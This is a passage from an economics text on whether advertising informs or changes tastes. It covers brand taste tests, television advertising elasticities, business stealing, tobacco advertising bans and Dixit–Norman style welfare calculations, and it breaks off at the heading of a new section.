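In *Consumer Misinformation and the Brand Premium*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and Sanders (2018) ran blind taste tests in five supermarkets near Chicago, where 1,119 shoppers compared the store's own cookies, Greek yogurt or ice cream with a leading national brand. Only 44% expected to prefer the store brand, but 73% did, so many were clearly mistaken about their own tastes. For 440 of these shoppers, the researchers could also compare purchases before and after the test with those of other customers who had visited the same stores on the same days. In the week after the test, the store brand's share of the 440 shoppers' purchases rose by 15 percentage points, from a base of 8%. The gain fell to 8 points over the rest of the first month and to 2 points over the next four months.

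The shoppers chose whether to take part, so they may have been unusually open to store brands. The researchers checked that the two groups' earlier purchases had followed similar trends, which lessens this concern. The decline is harder to interpret. The researchers think shoppers gradually forgot the result, and their more detailed analysis of yogurt purchases did not support habit as the explanation for the persistence. But national brands' packaging and advertising may also have revived the old preference in people who still remembered what they had chosen.

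### Switching the preference on and off

One could separate these explanations by reminding some shoppers of their own result a few months later. If they then went back to the store brand, they had probably forgotten the result. If they remembered it and still wanted the national brand, a mistake about flavour could no longer explain their choice.

The same idea applies to advertising that repeats what everybody knows. Suppose people want a chocolate bar more during each campaign and less between campaigns, although they could have described its taste and price correctly throughout. Since they already knew these facts, this would be good evidence that the advertising does something other than inform, but it would not prove that their tastes change. A reminder can lead someone to buy a chocolate bar that she would have enjoyed all along but had not thought of. To find out whether tastes change,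 one could put the bar in front of people in both periods, so that they need no reminder, and see whether they would pay more for it during the campaign.

### Why the answer varies between markets

Bagwell concludes from decades of research that no single view of advertising is valid in all settings. The effect of expertise on purchases also depends on the product. Bronnenberg and colleagues found that across 50 categories of health product, being a pharmacist or physician reduced the probability of buying a national brand by about a quarter. Across 241 categories of food and drink, being a chef reduced it by only 2%. Chefs bought store brands of salt, sugar and baking soda more often than the average consumer, 77% of the time against 60%, but brands of salt can't differ much. For most foods, mistakes seem to explain little of what people pay for the brand. The national brands may taste better,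 or chefs may enjoy a familiar label as much as anyone else.

The same advertisement may also affect two people differently. A car advertisement may inform one viewer about a safer braking system and make another discontented with a car that already has it. An evaluator who classified the whole campaign as one kind of change would miss either the first viewer's gain or the second viewer's loss.

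## Measure whether advertising created demand or moved it between sellers

The monopolist in the earlier examples has no competitors, so any extra units it sells after advertising add to total sales of that kind of product. Most advertisers do have competitors, and when a yogurt brand's campaign succeeds, some of the new customers would otherwise have bought another yogurt, some a different snack, and some nothing. Economists call the sales a firm gains from its rivals business stealing. Galbraith's worry about created wants applies more to someone who takes up smoking because of an advertisement than to a smoker who changes brands, so an evaluator needs to know how much of a campaign's success is business stealing.

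### The same campaign at three levels

Suppose a firm sells 10,000 units of its brand each month in a product category with total monthly sales of 100,000. It raises its advertising by 50% and sells 100 more units. Of these, 70 go to people who would otherwise have bought a rival brand, and 30 go to people who would have bought nothing in the category. Total sales in the category therefore rise by 30 units.

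Economists usually report such effects as an advertising elasticity, the percentage change in sales divided by the percentage change in advertising that caused it. The brand's sales rose by 1% after a 50% increase in advertising, so its elasticity is 1/50, or 0.02. If the firm did a tenth of the category's advertising before the campaign, the campaign raised the category's advertising by 5% and the category's sales by 0.03%. The category's elasticity is then 0.03/5, or 0.006, less than a third of the brand's.

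Adding up what each brand gains from its own advertising would also overstate the category's growth, because some of those gains come from other brands. If ten equal firms ran this campaign and the effects accumulated, each would win 100 units and lose 70 to the others. The category would grow by 300 units, although each firm could truthfully say that its campaign had sold 100. Suppose each unit earns a profit of 4 and each campaign costs 200. A firm that advertises alone gains 400 − 200 = 200. When all ten advertise, each gains only 30 × 4 − 200 = −80. But a firm that stopped while the others continued would lose 70 units, worth 280, so all ten keep advertising at a loss.

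The 30 new units may not add to total consumption either. If they cost 10 each, buyers have spent 300 more on this category and may have spent 300 less on something else. Total consumption rises only if people save less, borrow more or earn more, for instance by working longer hours.

### Brands

Some of the best evidence on brands comes from American supermarkets. *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability* (Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman, 2021) used weekly records from more than 12,000 stores to estimate how television advertising affected sales of 288 brands between 2010 and 2014. Firms advertise most where and when people are already inclined to buy, which would bias a simple comparison, so the researchers adjusted for lasting differences between stores, for the season and for national trends. Much of the remaining variation in advertising was close to accidental, because firms buy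 most television time in bulk and well in advance, and so have little control over exactly how much advertising each area gets in a given week.

The median elasticity was 0.014 and the mean 0.023. At the median, a brand that advertised 10% more would eventually sell 0.14% more. For two thirds of the brands, the researchers could not statistically distinguish the effect from zero. When they compared only neighbouring counties on either side of a television market's border, they got nearly the same distribution of estimates.

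These effects are much smaller than economists had believed. Earlier reviews of the published literature reported average long-run elasticities above 0.15. Shapiro and colleagues suggest that journals may have favoured studies that found large effects, and that some studies did not adjust enough for firms' choice of when and where to advertise. In their own data, leaving out these adjustments roughly doubled the median elasticity. The closest precedent is a set of experiments from the 1980s in which researchers randomly varied the advertisements households received. The average elasticity for established products was 0.05.

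An elasticity of 0.014 is too small to make much advertising profitable. The median brand in the sample had yearly sales of $341 million and spent $10.5 million on television advertising. For a brand with these figures, 1% more advertising would cost $105,000 and bring in about $48,000 of sales. If the manufacturer keeps 30% of that as profit, it earns about $14,000 and loses about $91,000 overall. Shapiro and colleagues calculated returns for each brand and found that more than 80% of brands lost money on a typical week's advertising. Only about a third appeared to gain from their whole schedule compared with not advertising at all, and for many brands the estimates were too uncertain to tell.

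This undermines any attempt to infer advertising's power from how much firms spend on it, as Galbraith did. Firms may spend heavily because managers overestimate what advertising achieves, or because they fear for their careers if they admit that a campaign failed. However, the estimates cover only television advertising for established packaged goods, and the researchers warn that they may not apply to new products.

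Experiments can also give imprecise estimates, because people's purchases vary far more than any campaign is likely to change them. Lewis and Rao (2015), in *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, analysed 25 large online experiments, most of which reached millions of customers, with American retailers and brokerages. The median confidence interval for the return on investment, meaning the range of returns compatible with the data, was over 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, a firm might be unable to tell a 50% loss from a 50% profit.

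Even an experiment with two million people can leave the return on advertising very uncertain. Suppose customers spend $10 each on average, with a standard deviation of $100, a ratio Lewis and Rao often found. An advertiser shows a campaign to a million people at 20 cents each and withholds it from another million. If half of each extra dollar of sales is profit, the campaign breaks even when it raises spending by 40 cents a person. But chance differences between the two groups give the estimate a 95% margin of error of about 28 cents either way. That is 14 cents of profit, or 70% of the campaign's cost, so the interval for the return is about 140 percentage points wide. Cutting it to a tenth of that width would take a hundred times as many people.

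Business stealing is even harder to measure because a campaign may take sales from several rivals. Where their data allowed, Shapiro and colleagues also estimated how each brand's sales responded to its leading competitor's advertising. The competitor's advertising significantly raised sales for about 10% of these brands and significantly lowered them for another 10%, and the average effect was close to zero. Chance alone would produce significant results for about 2.5% of brands in each direction, so some of the effects are probably real.

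However, an average near zero does not show that business stealing is rare. If all 70 stolen units in the campaign described above came from one rival of the same size, a 50% rise in the advertiser's spending would cut that rival's sales by 0.7%, an elasticity of −0.014. The middle half of the researchers' estimates ran from −0.036 to 0.035, so an effect that small would be hard to detect in such data, even though 70% of the advertiser's gain would have come from that rival.

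### Product categories

To find out whether a category has grown, researchers have to look beyond the advertised brand. Shapiro (2018), in *Positive Spillovers and Free Riding in Advertising of Prescription Pharmaceuticals*, did this for antidepressants, which drug companies began to advertise on American television in 1999. He used prescribing records from 1997 to 2003 to compare counties on opposite sides of the borders between television markets. In Ohio, for example, some counties receive Cleveland's stations while their neighbours receive Columbus's. People on the two sides of a border see different amounts of advertising, but a cold month or a factory closure should affect both sides in much the same way.

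A company's advertising raised sales of both its own antidepressant and its rivals'. At low levels of advertising, a rival's advertisements raised a drug's sales about two thirds as much as the company's own did. Shapiro also estimated a model in which a patient and doctor first decide whether to use an antidepressant, then which type, and then which drug. Advertising affected the first and last decisions, but its effect on total antidepressant sales was larger and lasted longer than its effect in taking sales from rivals.

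This is plausible given how people obtain these drugs. Much of the advertising describes depression and the side effects of treatment, and viewers may remember this but forget the brand. They must then see a doctor, who may prefer another drug. As a check, Shapiro tested whether advertising for over-the-counter sleep aids appeared to affect antidepressant sales, and found no economically significant effect. If he had not adjusted for lasting differences between areas and for national changes over time, he would have concluded that the advertising mainly took sales from competing drugs.

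Because rivals share the benefit, each company has an incentive to let the others advertise. Shapiro's simulations suggest that if the companies set their advertising jointly to maximize industry profits, they would advertise four times as much and the category would grow by 18%. He describes these figures as an upper bound. By contrast, each of the ten firms in the earlier example gained mostly at the others' expense, so all of them would have profited if they had all advertised less.

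Dubois and colleagues found both effects in the British market for crisps, or potato chips. For the simulated ban mentioned earlier, they used differences in what households watched on television to estimate how exposure to each brand's advertising affected purchases. Some advertising took sales from rivals and some raised rivals' sales, but overall it enlarged the market. If Walkers stopped advertising its main brand for a month, Pringles would gain slightly, while most other brands would sell less. A ban on all crisp advertising would reduce the quantity sold by about 15% if prices didn't change, and by about 10% after firms lowered their prices by an average of 4%.

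In the simulation, about two thirds of the shoppers who stopped buying crisps on a given occasion bought other junk food instead. Much of the new demand that advertising seems to create for crisps is therefore taken from sellers of chocolate and cake, so the measured amount of business stealing depends on how broadly the market is defined. The 15% figure also depends on the model, because no household in the data lived in a country without crisp advertising.

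Governments have banned tobacco advertising, so researchers can study what happens afterwards. Cigarette companies have long said that their advertising only persuades existing smokers to change brands. If so, a ban should have little effect on how many people smoke or start smoking. *Effectiveness of tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship bans on smoking prevalence* (Saad, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) combined studies from several countries. According to the reference work Tobacco in Australia, it found that bans were associated with 20% lower odds of smoking and a 37% lower risk of starting. A 20% drop in the odds means a smaller percentage drop in the number of smokers. If 25% of people smoke, the odds are 25 to 75, and reducing them by 20% leaves about 21% smoking.

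A reduction of that size is hard to reconcile with the companies' claim, but the bans may not have caused all of it. Respiratory Therapy, a trade publication, notes that most of the studies were observational and had no direct comparison group. A government that bans advertising may also raise tobacco taxes or pay for health campaigns, and these could account for part of the reduction. Akter (2023), in *A systematic review and network meta-analysis of population-level interventions*, lists both among the policies that probably do most to curb smoking.

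Comparing partial and complete advertising bans provides some evidence on whether advertising creates demand. *The Effect of Tobacco Advertising Bans on Tobacco Consumption* (Saffer and Chaloupka, 2000) compared 22 rich countries from 1970 to 1992. Comprehensive bans reduced consumption, but limited ones had little or no effect. This fits the idea that companies barred from television move their spending to billboards or sponsorship. If bans only reflected a government's hostility to smoking, we might expect consumption to fall somewhat after partial bans too, though governments that ban all tobacco advertising may simply be more determined to reduce smoking. The overall evidence makes it likely that tobacco advertising enlarges the market, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

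### When a larger market reflects better information

A category can also grow because people learn about something that serves a want they already had, as the buyer of the waterproof coat did. Many people with depression presumably wanted to feel better before they saw an advertisement but did not know that treatment could help.

Shapiro (2022), in *Promoting Wellness*, found that a 10% increase in antidepressant advertising led to 0.3% more new prescriptions, an elasticity of 0.03 for the category. The additional prescriptions were worth $32 million, and reductions in absence from work worth about $770 million followed. He found no effect on adverse reactions or on how often patients failed to take their medicine. Such a large improvement in attendance would be surprising if advertising had mainly brought in people who did not need treatment. But the gain of about $24 for each dollar of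 prescriptions is high enough to need confirmation from other data. The result also bears more directly on whether the treatment helped than on what the advertisements changed in patients' minds.

Business stealing can involve a change of taste. A campaign may teach a cola drinker to care about a new brand's image, so that she switches to it, even though the total amount of cola sold stays the same. The share of sales that is new to the market therefore cannot replace the tests of belief and taste described earlier. In the campaign that sold 100 units, the 30 new buyers may have learned a useful fact and the 70 who switched acquired a new want, or the reverse.

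### Total consumption

Galbraith's argument about ever-higher output concerns total consumption, where the evidence for it is weakest. In *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption*, Ashley, Granger and Schmalensee (1980) used quarterly American data from the 1950s to the 1970s to test for Granger causality. They tested whether past advertising helped to forecast consumption better than past consumption alone, and whether the reverse was true. Consumption helped to forecast advertising, but they found no significant evidence that advertising helped to forecast consumption. We would expect this result if firms set their advertising budgets according to their sales.

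The test could easily miss an effect that mattered. If the elasticity of total consumption with respect to advertising were only 0.01, a 10% rise in advertising would raise consumption by 0.1%, which ordinary movements in incomes and interest rates would hide. But Americans spent roughly $14 trillion on consumption in 2019, so 0.1% would be $14 billion. Shapiro and colleagues put American advertising spending that year at $256 billion, so a 10% increase would have cost about $26 billion. The extra consumption would therefore equal more than half the cost of the extra advertising. A test based on quarterly changes would also miss effects that build up over decades.

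Later work has found larger effects, but with stronger assumptions. Molinari and Turino (2018), in *Advertising and Aggregate Consumption: A Bayesian DSGE Assessment*, fitted a model of the American economy in which advertising can make households want more of a firm's product. They concluded that advertising raises total consumption and that people work more to pay for the extra consumption. Fraser and Paton (2003), in *Does Advertising Increase Labour Supply?*, found a positive long-run relationship between advertising and hours of work in Britain. Neither result is decisive, because the first depends on how the model assumes advertising affects preferences, and in the second a third factor could have changed both advertising and working hours over the years.

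The arrival of television offers a better comparison, because some American cities received it years before others for reasons that had little to do with how their residents spent money. *The Role of Television in Household Debt* (Baker and George, 2010) used household surveys from the 1950s to compare families with early and late access. Families with television were more likely to borrow for household goods and carried more debt for durable goods, but the paper found no such association with total non-mortgage debt. Families may therefore have borrowed for refrigerators instead of other things. The programmes, rather than the advertisements, may also have led families to borrow, by making them want the kitchens they saw in dramas.

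Before reunification, most East Germans could receive West German television, including advertisements for goods they could not buy, but distance and terrain kept the signal from reaching a few areas. In *A Tear in the Iron Curtain*, Bursztyn and Cantoni (2016) compared what people with and without access bought after reunification. They found no significant difference in total consumption, but people who had been able to watch Western television spent more of their money on the kinds of goods it had advertised heavily. This difference disappeared by 1998.

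This is fairly good evidence that years of exposure can change what people buy without changing how much they spend overall. It gives little support to the claim that advertising raises total consumption, but it does not rule out Galbraith's worry about created wants. If advertising moves $300 of a family's spending from a holiday to a new sofa, total consumption is the same, but the family may still have wanted the sofa only because of the advertising.

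### Tastes that take decades to form

Most of these estimates come from changes in advertising over weeks or months, but people form some tastes much more slowly. In *The Evolution of Brand Preferences*, Bronnenberg, Dubé and Gentzkow (2012) studied Americans who had moved from one state to another. The leading brands of many packaged goods differ between regions, so the researchers could compare migrants' purchases with those of lifelong residents of their old and new states. About 60% of the gap between migrants and lifelong residents of the new state closed as soon as the migrants moved. The rest took more than twenty years to halve.

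Suppose a woman moves from the state where she grew up, where brand A has 60% of its market, to a state where it has 20%. On average, people like her would choose brand A about 36% of the time soon after the move. More than twenty years later, they would still choose it about 28% of the time, even though they had faced the same prices, shops and advertisements as their neighbours since moving. The immediate change reflects what is on sale and how firms promote it in the new state, while the remaining difference, which shrinks slowly, reflects their past.

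The study shows that past surroundings can affect purchases for decades. Advertising was one part of those surroundings, but the study does not isolate its effect, because people who grew up with brand A also ate it, saw it in their parents' cupboards and found it in every shop. The findings also concern the choice between brands, so they do not show whether growing up among advertisements makes people want more packaged food in total.

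Studies of short campaigns cannot detect influence of this kind. In their main estimates, Shapiro and colleagues assume that the effect of an advertisement fades by 10% a week, so that about half is left after seven weeks and almost nothing after a year. They must also adjust for lasting differences between stores, because a firm may advertise heavily in a city where people already like its brand. But if decades of advertising had made people there like the brand, the same adjustment would remove that effect. Shapiro acknowledges the same problem in his work on antidepressants, where his method could not identify an effect if advertising stayed at a constant high level in Columbus and a constant low level in Cleveland.

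Estimates for the crisp market suggest how much the length of an advertising stoppage can matter. When Dubois and colleagues simulated one month without advertising for Walkers' main brand, the brand's sales fell by 1.6%. Their estimate of a 15% fall in the whole market assumed that every brand had stopped advertising long enough for the effects of past campaigns to wear off. Even this longer comparison allows less than a year for those effects to fade, and it applies to adults who had seen crisp advertisements since childhood.

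Measuring the effect of a lifetime of advertising would require a comparison with similar people who grew up without it. East Germans in areas without Western television come close for one kind of exposure, and people who grow up under complete tobacco bans will too, but no such group exists for consumer advertising in general. An estimate from a four-week campaign is therefore best read as the effect of four more weeks of advertising on people who have already seen years of it.

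## Calculate gains and losses under earlier and later tastes

Suppose the monopolist's campaign cost 5 and moved demand from Q = 10 − P to Q = 12 − P by changing people's tastes, without telling them anything new. As before, the firm raised its price from 6 to 7 and sold 5 units instead of 4. Its profit rose from 16 to 25 before paying for the advertising, or to 20 afterward, a net gain of 4 under either set of tastes. The effect on consumers depends on which tastes the evaluator uses to value the five units.

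### Judging by the tastes people had before

Braithwaite made the first calculation of this kind in 1928, in a paper that Bagwell calls perceptive but largely forgotten. She assumed that the demand curve before advertising showed what people truly wanted, and argued that advertising leads them to buy the wrong quantities.

Under the earlier tastes, the first four units are worth 32 in total and gave people a surplus of 8 at the original price of 6. A fifth unit adds 5.5, for a total of 37.5, but people now pay 35 for the five units, so their surplus falls by 5.5 to 2.5. Of that loss, 4 comes from paying 1 more for each of the four units they would have bought anyway, and 1.5 comes from paying 7 for a unit worth 5.5.

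Braithwaite showed that by this standard consumers can gain only if the price falls. If the firm had kept its price at 6, people would have bought six units after the campaign. They would have paid 6 each for a fifth unit worth 5.5 and a sixth worth 4.5, losing 2 in total. Braithwaite allowed that a firm with more sales may produce more cheaply and charge less, but in this example the price would have to fall to about 5.53 before consumers broke even. Even if larger-scale production cut the unit cost to zero, the most profitable price would be 6.

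### Holding the tastes fixed and counting profits

A full assessment of welfare must also include the firm's profit, as Dixit and Norman's does. According to Bagwell, they were flexible about which tastes to use, but insisted on using the same ones to measure welfare before and after the campaign.

Under the later tastes, the first four units are worth 40. The evaluator also applies this value to the period before the campaign, so consumers' surplus at the old price of 6 was 16. The fifth unit is worth 7.5, which raises the total value to 47.5. Consumers now pay 35 for the five units, so their surplus is 12.5, a loss of 3.5. They still lose 4 from the higher price on the first four units, but they gain 0.5 on the fifth.

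Under the moving standard, which evaluates each situation by the tastes consumers have in it, consumers gain 4.5. This is 8 more than the result under later tastes, because the moving standard also includes the increase of 2 in the value of each of the four original units.

| | Earlier tastes | Later tastes | Moving standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher price on the four original units | −4 | −4 | −4 |
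| Fifth unit, bought for 7 | −1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Higher value of the four original units | 0 | 0 | +8 |
| **Change for consumers** | **−5.5** | **−3.5** | **+4.5** |
| Change in profit after advertising | +4 | +4 | +4 |
| **Change in total welfare** | **−1.5** | **+0.5** | **+8.5** |

A quicker way to reach the totals under the two fixed standards is to leave out the 4 that consumers lose through the higher price, because the firm gains it. That leaves one more unit, which costs 2 to make, and a campaign that costs 5. By earlier tastes the unit is worth 5.5, so society gains 3.5 from it but loses 1.5 overall after the cost of the campaign. By later tastes the unit is worth 7.5, so society gains 5.5 from it and 0.5 overall. These totals assume that the campaign used up resources worth the full 5. If part of that were profit for an advertising agency, that part would be a transfer too.

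The fifth unit is worth more than it costs to make even by the earlier tastes, because a monopolist restricts its sales to keep its price high. Schmalensee (1982), in *Advertising and Market Structure*, notes that offsetting this restriction is the only way advertising can improve efficiency in Dixit and Norman's model. The campaign partly corrects the low sales caused by the firm's high price, and a lower price would have corrected them without advertising.

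### Why the firm advertises too much

Dixit and Norman's main result concerns small changes in advertising. Let Q₀ be the number of units sold beforehand, ΔP the rise in price and ΔΠ the change in profit after paying for the advertising. The change in total welfare, ΔW, is then

- ΔΠ − Q₀ΔP − Z by earlier tastes, where Z is what consumers lose on the additional units, and
- ΔΠ − Q₀ΔP + Y by later tastes, where Y is what they gain on them.

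In the example, ΔΠ = 4, Q₀ΔP = 4 × 1 = 4, Z = 1.5 and Y = 0.5, which gives −1.5 and +0.5 as before.

Z and Y shrink much faster than the other terms as the change in advertising gets smaller. Each is an additional quantity multiplied by a difference between price and value, and a smaller campaign reduces both. Suppose that a campaign a tenth as strong moves demand only to Q = 10.2 − P. The price rises to 6.1 and sales rise to 4.1. People pay 0.4 more for the original four units, a tenth of the previous amount. But Z is only 0.015 and Y only 0.005, a hundredth of their previous values. For small changes one can therefore ignore them, and by either standard

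ΔW ≈ ΔΠ − Q₀ΔP.

The small campaign benefits society only if it raises profit by more than about 0.4. If it raises profit by 0.2, the firm will run it, although consumers lose about twice what the firm gains. This illustrates Dixit and Norman's conclusion that profitability is necessary but not sufficient for a small amount of such advertising to be socially desirable.

The formula also applies to the last bit of advertising in a larger campaign. Suppose the firm can shift demand up by any amount a, at a cost of 1.25a², so that demand becomes Q = 10 + a − P. Its profit after paying for advertising is 16 + 4a − a², which is greatest when a = 2. This is the campaign in the table, which costs 5.

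If the firm cut a from 2 to 1.9, its profit would fall from 20 to 19.99 and its price from 7 to 6.95, which would save consumers about 0.25 on the roughly five units they buy. Total welfare would rise by about 0.24, whether the evaluator uses people's tastes at the full campaign or at the slightly smaller one. The argument does not depend on these numbers, because a slight cut from the most profitable amount of advertising barely reduces the firm's profit. If the cut also lowers the price, consumers gain, so the firm must have been advertising too much.

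Society would still be better off with a half-strength campaign than with no advertising. By the later tastes, the half-strength campaign would raise total welfare by about 1.6, compared with 0.5 for the full campaign. By the tastes people had before any advertising, the half-strength campaign would raise total welfare by about 0.6, while the full campaign lowers it by 1.5. The case for cutting back is stronger by these original tastes than by those at a = 1.9, because by the original tastes each additional unit people buy is worth clearly less to them than its price.

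The result depends on advertising raising the price. Tremblay and Tremblay (2012), in *New Perspectives on Industrial Organization*, use this dependence to test whether a monopoly advertises too much or too little when its advertising changes tastes and has no wider side effects. The firm advertises too much if advertising raises its price, too little if advertising lowers it, and the right amount if the price stays the same.

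Advertising sometimes lowers prices. Bagwell describes a study by Glazer of a 1978 newspaper strike that cut off much grocery advertising in Queens, New York. The prices of a few commonly advertised groceries rose there relative to Long Island during the strike and then returned to normal. Milyo and Waldfogel found that after a court overturned Rhode Island's ban on advertising alcohol prices in 1996, shops substantially cut the prices of the products they advertised. But in both cases shops were advertising their prices, which helps people compare offers. These studies are poor evidence about the kind of advertising Dixit and Norman had in mind, a manufacturer's campaign to make its brand more desirable.

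### The value added to units people already buy

In a 1979 comment, Fisher and McGowan objected to leaving out the 8 by which the original four units rose in value. As Bagwell explains their point, people may value the prestige that advertising gives a product. Someone who would have bought a watch anyway then gets more for her money, and a calculation that holds the watch's value constant misses her gain.

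Dixit and Norman published a reply the same year. Bagwell says they acknowledged that their method leaves out the added value, and Schmalensee reports that they thought it improper to count it. Their position is understandable, because it is hard to subtract a surplus measured by one set of tastes from a surplus measured by another.

The two sides seem to have had different kinds of advertising in mind. If the watch's owner already cared about prestige, the later-tastes standard understates her gain, because it treats the prestige as something she already had before the campaign created it. If she has only come to care more about owning the watch, Dixit and Norman's position is stronger.

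Tremblay and Tremblay give an example in which useful information does not support Fisher and McGowan. Suppose advertising tells people that broccoli is good for their health. Those who already ate it were getting the health benefit without knowing it. The later demand curve better measures what broccoli was worth to them all along, so the evaluator should use it for the situation before the campaign too. If the price has risen, these people now pay more for the same benefit. Only those who eat more broccoli because of the news become healthier.

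Schmalensee objected to the choice of a fixed standard itself. He considered advertising that increases sales without changing the price, so that Q₀ΔP is zero. Whether the firm advertises too much depends on whether people value the last unit they buy at more or less than its price. They value it at less if their true tastes are the ones they had before any advertising, which means the firm advertises too much. If their true tastes are instead the ones they would have after unlimited advertising, they value it at more, and the firm advertises too little. An evaluator who starts from the original tastes has therefore already assumed that the firm advertises too much.

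This objection has less force when advertising raises the price, since the firm in the example advertises too much by both the original tastes and the tastes its campaign produces. But if people's true valuations were above those behind Q = 17 − P, consumers would gain more from buying extra units than they lost from the higher price, and the firm would be advertising too little. Few products are likely to be so undervalued, but an effective vaccine might be.

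### Markets with more than one consumer

In *Advertising and Welfare: Comment*, Carl Shapiro (1980) pointed out that a demand curve does not show who is buying. When Dixit and Norman use the later tastes, they value the units sold before the campaign as though they had gone to the people who want them most after it. This causes no problem with a single consumer, but with several, the earlier buyers may be different people.

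Suppose that each person buys at most one unit, and that the campaign raises everyone's valuation by 2, with two exceptions. The fourth buyer, who valued the product at 6.5, still values it at 6.5. A sixth person, who valued it at 4.5 and did not buy it, comes to value it at 8.5. The later demand curve is still Q = 12 − P, because these two people have swapped the valuations that a uniform increase of 2 would have given them. At the new price of 7, the fourth buyer drops out, and the fifth and sixth people buy.

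Under the later tastes, the four original buyers valued their units at 11.5, 10.5, 9.5 and 6.5, a total of 38 instead of 40, so their surplus before the campaign was 14. Consumers' surplus after the campaign is 12.5, so consumers lose 1.5 instead of 3.5. The campaign has moved a unit from someone who values it at 6.5 to someone who values it at 8.5, a gain of 2 that cannot be inferred from the demand curves alone. Total welfare therefore rises by 2.5 instead of 0.5.

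Such a shift can also count against advertising. Judged by the earlier tastes, the campaign has moved a unit from someone who values it at 6.5 to someone who values it at 4.5, so consumers lose 7.5 instead of 5.5, and total welfare falls by 3.5. Shapiro's objection is a good reason to find out who buys before and after a campaign, but the evaluator still has to choose between the earlier and later valuations.

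The objection is most damaging when advertising reaches people who did not know the product existed. Suppose these people have the same range of tastes as existing customers, and the price stays at 6. Existing customers gain a surplus of 8 on four units, or 2 per unit on average, and the firm earns 4 per unit. Each new sale is worth an average of 6 to society but only 4 to the firm. The firm would not spend 5 on advertising to win one such sale, although society would gain 1 if it did. Nobody's tastes have changed, so the firm advertises too little whether welfare is measured by earlier or later tastes.

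### When a monopolist advertises too little

Bagwell uses the moving standard to develop Fisher and McGowan's approach into a general argument for cases where advertising adds real value to the product. People may pay more per unit, but they also value each unit more.

In the example, suppose the firm increased a from 2 to 2.1. It would raise its price by 0.05, and consumers would pay about 0.25 more for their five units. Each unit would also be worth 0.1 more to them, a total of 0.5. Since the firm's profit would hardly change, total welfare would rise by about 0.25. By this standard, total welfare keeps rising until a reaches about 3.4, well beyond the firm's choice of 2. Judged by the tastes that exist at a = 2, it peaks when a is about 1.1. The choice of standard therefore affects both whether the campaign was worth running and whether the firm should have done more or less of it.

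If advertising does not raise the price, a monopolist always advertises too little by the moving standard. If it does raise the price, Bagwell gives two conditions that together guarantee too little advertising: the advertising must add more value for people who would buy anyway than for the buyer who is only just willing to buy, and further advertising must not reduce the number of units sold.

This happens because the firm can charge no more than its least keen buyers will pay. Suppose advertising makes a watch worth 30 more to its keenest buyers but only 10 more to the least keen. To sell the same number of watches, the firm can raise the price by only 10. It gains 10 per watch, while the watch's value to most buyers rises by more than that. The firm therefore stops advertising when further advertising would still bring more total benefit than it costs.

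Under Nichols's version of the requirement, buyers benefit when advertising raises the prestige from each unit of a good by a larger percentage than it raises the price. The brooch in the earlier example cost 60 and provided one unit of prestige. If advertising raises the prestige to one and a half units and the price to 80, each unit of prestige costs about 53, and the buyer is better off. At a price of 100, it would cost about 67, and she would be worse off. Bagwell notes that the amount of prestige is hard to observe, which makes this condition hard to check.

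These results assume that the firm charges everyone the same price. A firm that can aim its advertising at particular groups and charge each a different price may capture the value it adds, which removes its reason for advertising too little. The results also assume that people either like the advertising or can avoid it. If a firm can profit from advertisements that people hate but cannot avoid, it may again advertise too much.

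### Rival firms

Dixit and Norman also examined markets with a few large firms, then markets in which many firms sell slightly different products. They found that the argument that advertising is excessive became stronger at each step.

Business stealing is one reason to expect this. In the earlier example, a firm that advertised alone gained 200 but cost its rivals 280, so the firms' combined profit fell by 80. If prices did not change and the effects on tastes were small, society also lost about 80. A monopolist in the same position would have taken no sales from anyone, so its gain of 200 would also have been a gain to society. Firms with rivals can therefore advertise too much even when advertising does not raise prices.

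Competition need not have this effect when advertising is purely informative. Schmalensee describes a 1977 model by Gerard Butters in which people learn about sellers and their prices only from advertisements sent at random. Suppose buyers will pay up to 10 for a product that costs 2 to make, and each advertisement costs 1. Society gains 8 when an advertisement reaches someone who would otherwise not have bought, so more advertising is worthwhile until only one person in eight has received none. At that point, another advertisement has a one-in-eight chance of producing a gain of 8, so its expected gain of 1 equals its cost.

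Firms stop advertising at the same point. A firm that advertises the highest price, 10, makes a sale only when the buyer has received no other offer. It therefore earns 8 one time in eight, which again just covers the cost of the advertisement. But competition does not guarantee the right amount of advertising, even when advertising only informs. When Butters allowed people who had received no advertisements to look for sellers themselves, he found that firms advertised too much and people searched too little.

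### A buyer who ends up with less of everything

In all these calculations, the campaign leaves consumers with more of the product and less money for other things. Whether this makes them better off depends on how much they value the product, so the evaluator has to choose between earlier and later tastes. In Steedman's case of a seller who pays for promotion with his own goods, the buyer's gain or loss is the same under either set of tastes.

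Steedman's model has two goods and no money. Suppose a winemaker has 100 bottles of wine and a baker has 100 loaves of bread. The winemaker likes to have exactly one loaf with each bottle. The baker values a bottle and a loaf equally, however much he has of either, so bottles trade for loaves one for one. The winemaker trades 50 bottles for 50 loaves, and each ends up with 50 bottles and 50 loaves.

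Now suppose the winemaker uses 10 bottles for promotion, after which the baker values a bottle at one and a half loaves. The winemaker has 90 bottles left and trades 36 of them for 54 loaves, so he consumes 54 of each good. The baker ends up with 36 bottles and 46 loaves, down from 50 of each.

The value of the baker's consumption fell from 100 loaves to 82 by his earlier tastes, and from 125 loaves to 100 by his later tastes. He is also worse off by any other fixed tastes that value having more wine and more bread. He would have kept his 100 loaves if he had never traded, so the trade is worse than no trade by his earlier tastes and no better by his later tastes.

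The winemaker gains because the better terms on the 50 bottles he used to sell are worth 25 loaves to him, while the 10 bottles he uses for promotion are worth only 15 at the new rate. If the promotion had raised the baker's valuation of a bottle only to 1.1 loaves, the better terms would have been worth 5 loaves and the promotion bottles 11, leaving the winemaker 6 loaves worse off.

Steedman's conclusion requires either that buyers' willingness to exchange one good for the other does not vary with how much they have, or that a trade association promotes the product on behalf of all its sellers. He also assumes that the seller wants more of both goods as he becomes richer. If a richer winemaker wanted much less wine for himself, the baker might end up with more wine and less bread, and his tastes would matter again.

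The moving standard does not give a clear result even here. Measured in loaves, the baker's goods were worth 100 by his old tastes and are worth 100 by his new ones, so he seems to have lost nothing. Measured in bottles, they were worth 100 and are now worth about 67, so he seems to have lost a third. Someone who thinks promotion makes each bottle more enjoyable could still argue that 36 glamorous bottles give the baker more pleasure than 50 plain ones did. But that argument would need evidence about his enjoyment, not just the rate at which he now trades bread for wine.

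## Choose a rule for comparing outcomes when tastes differ

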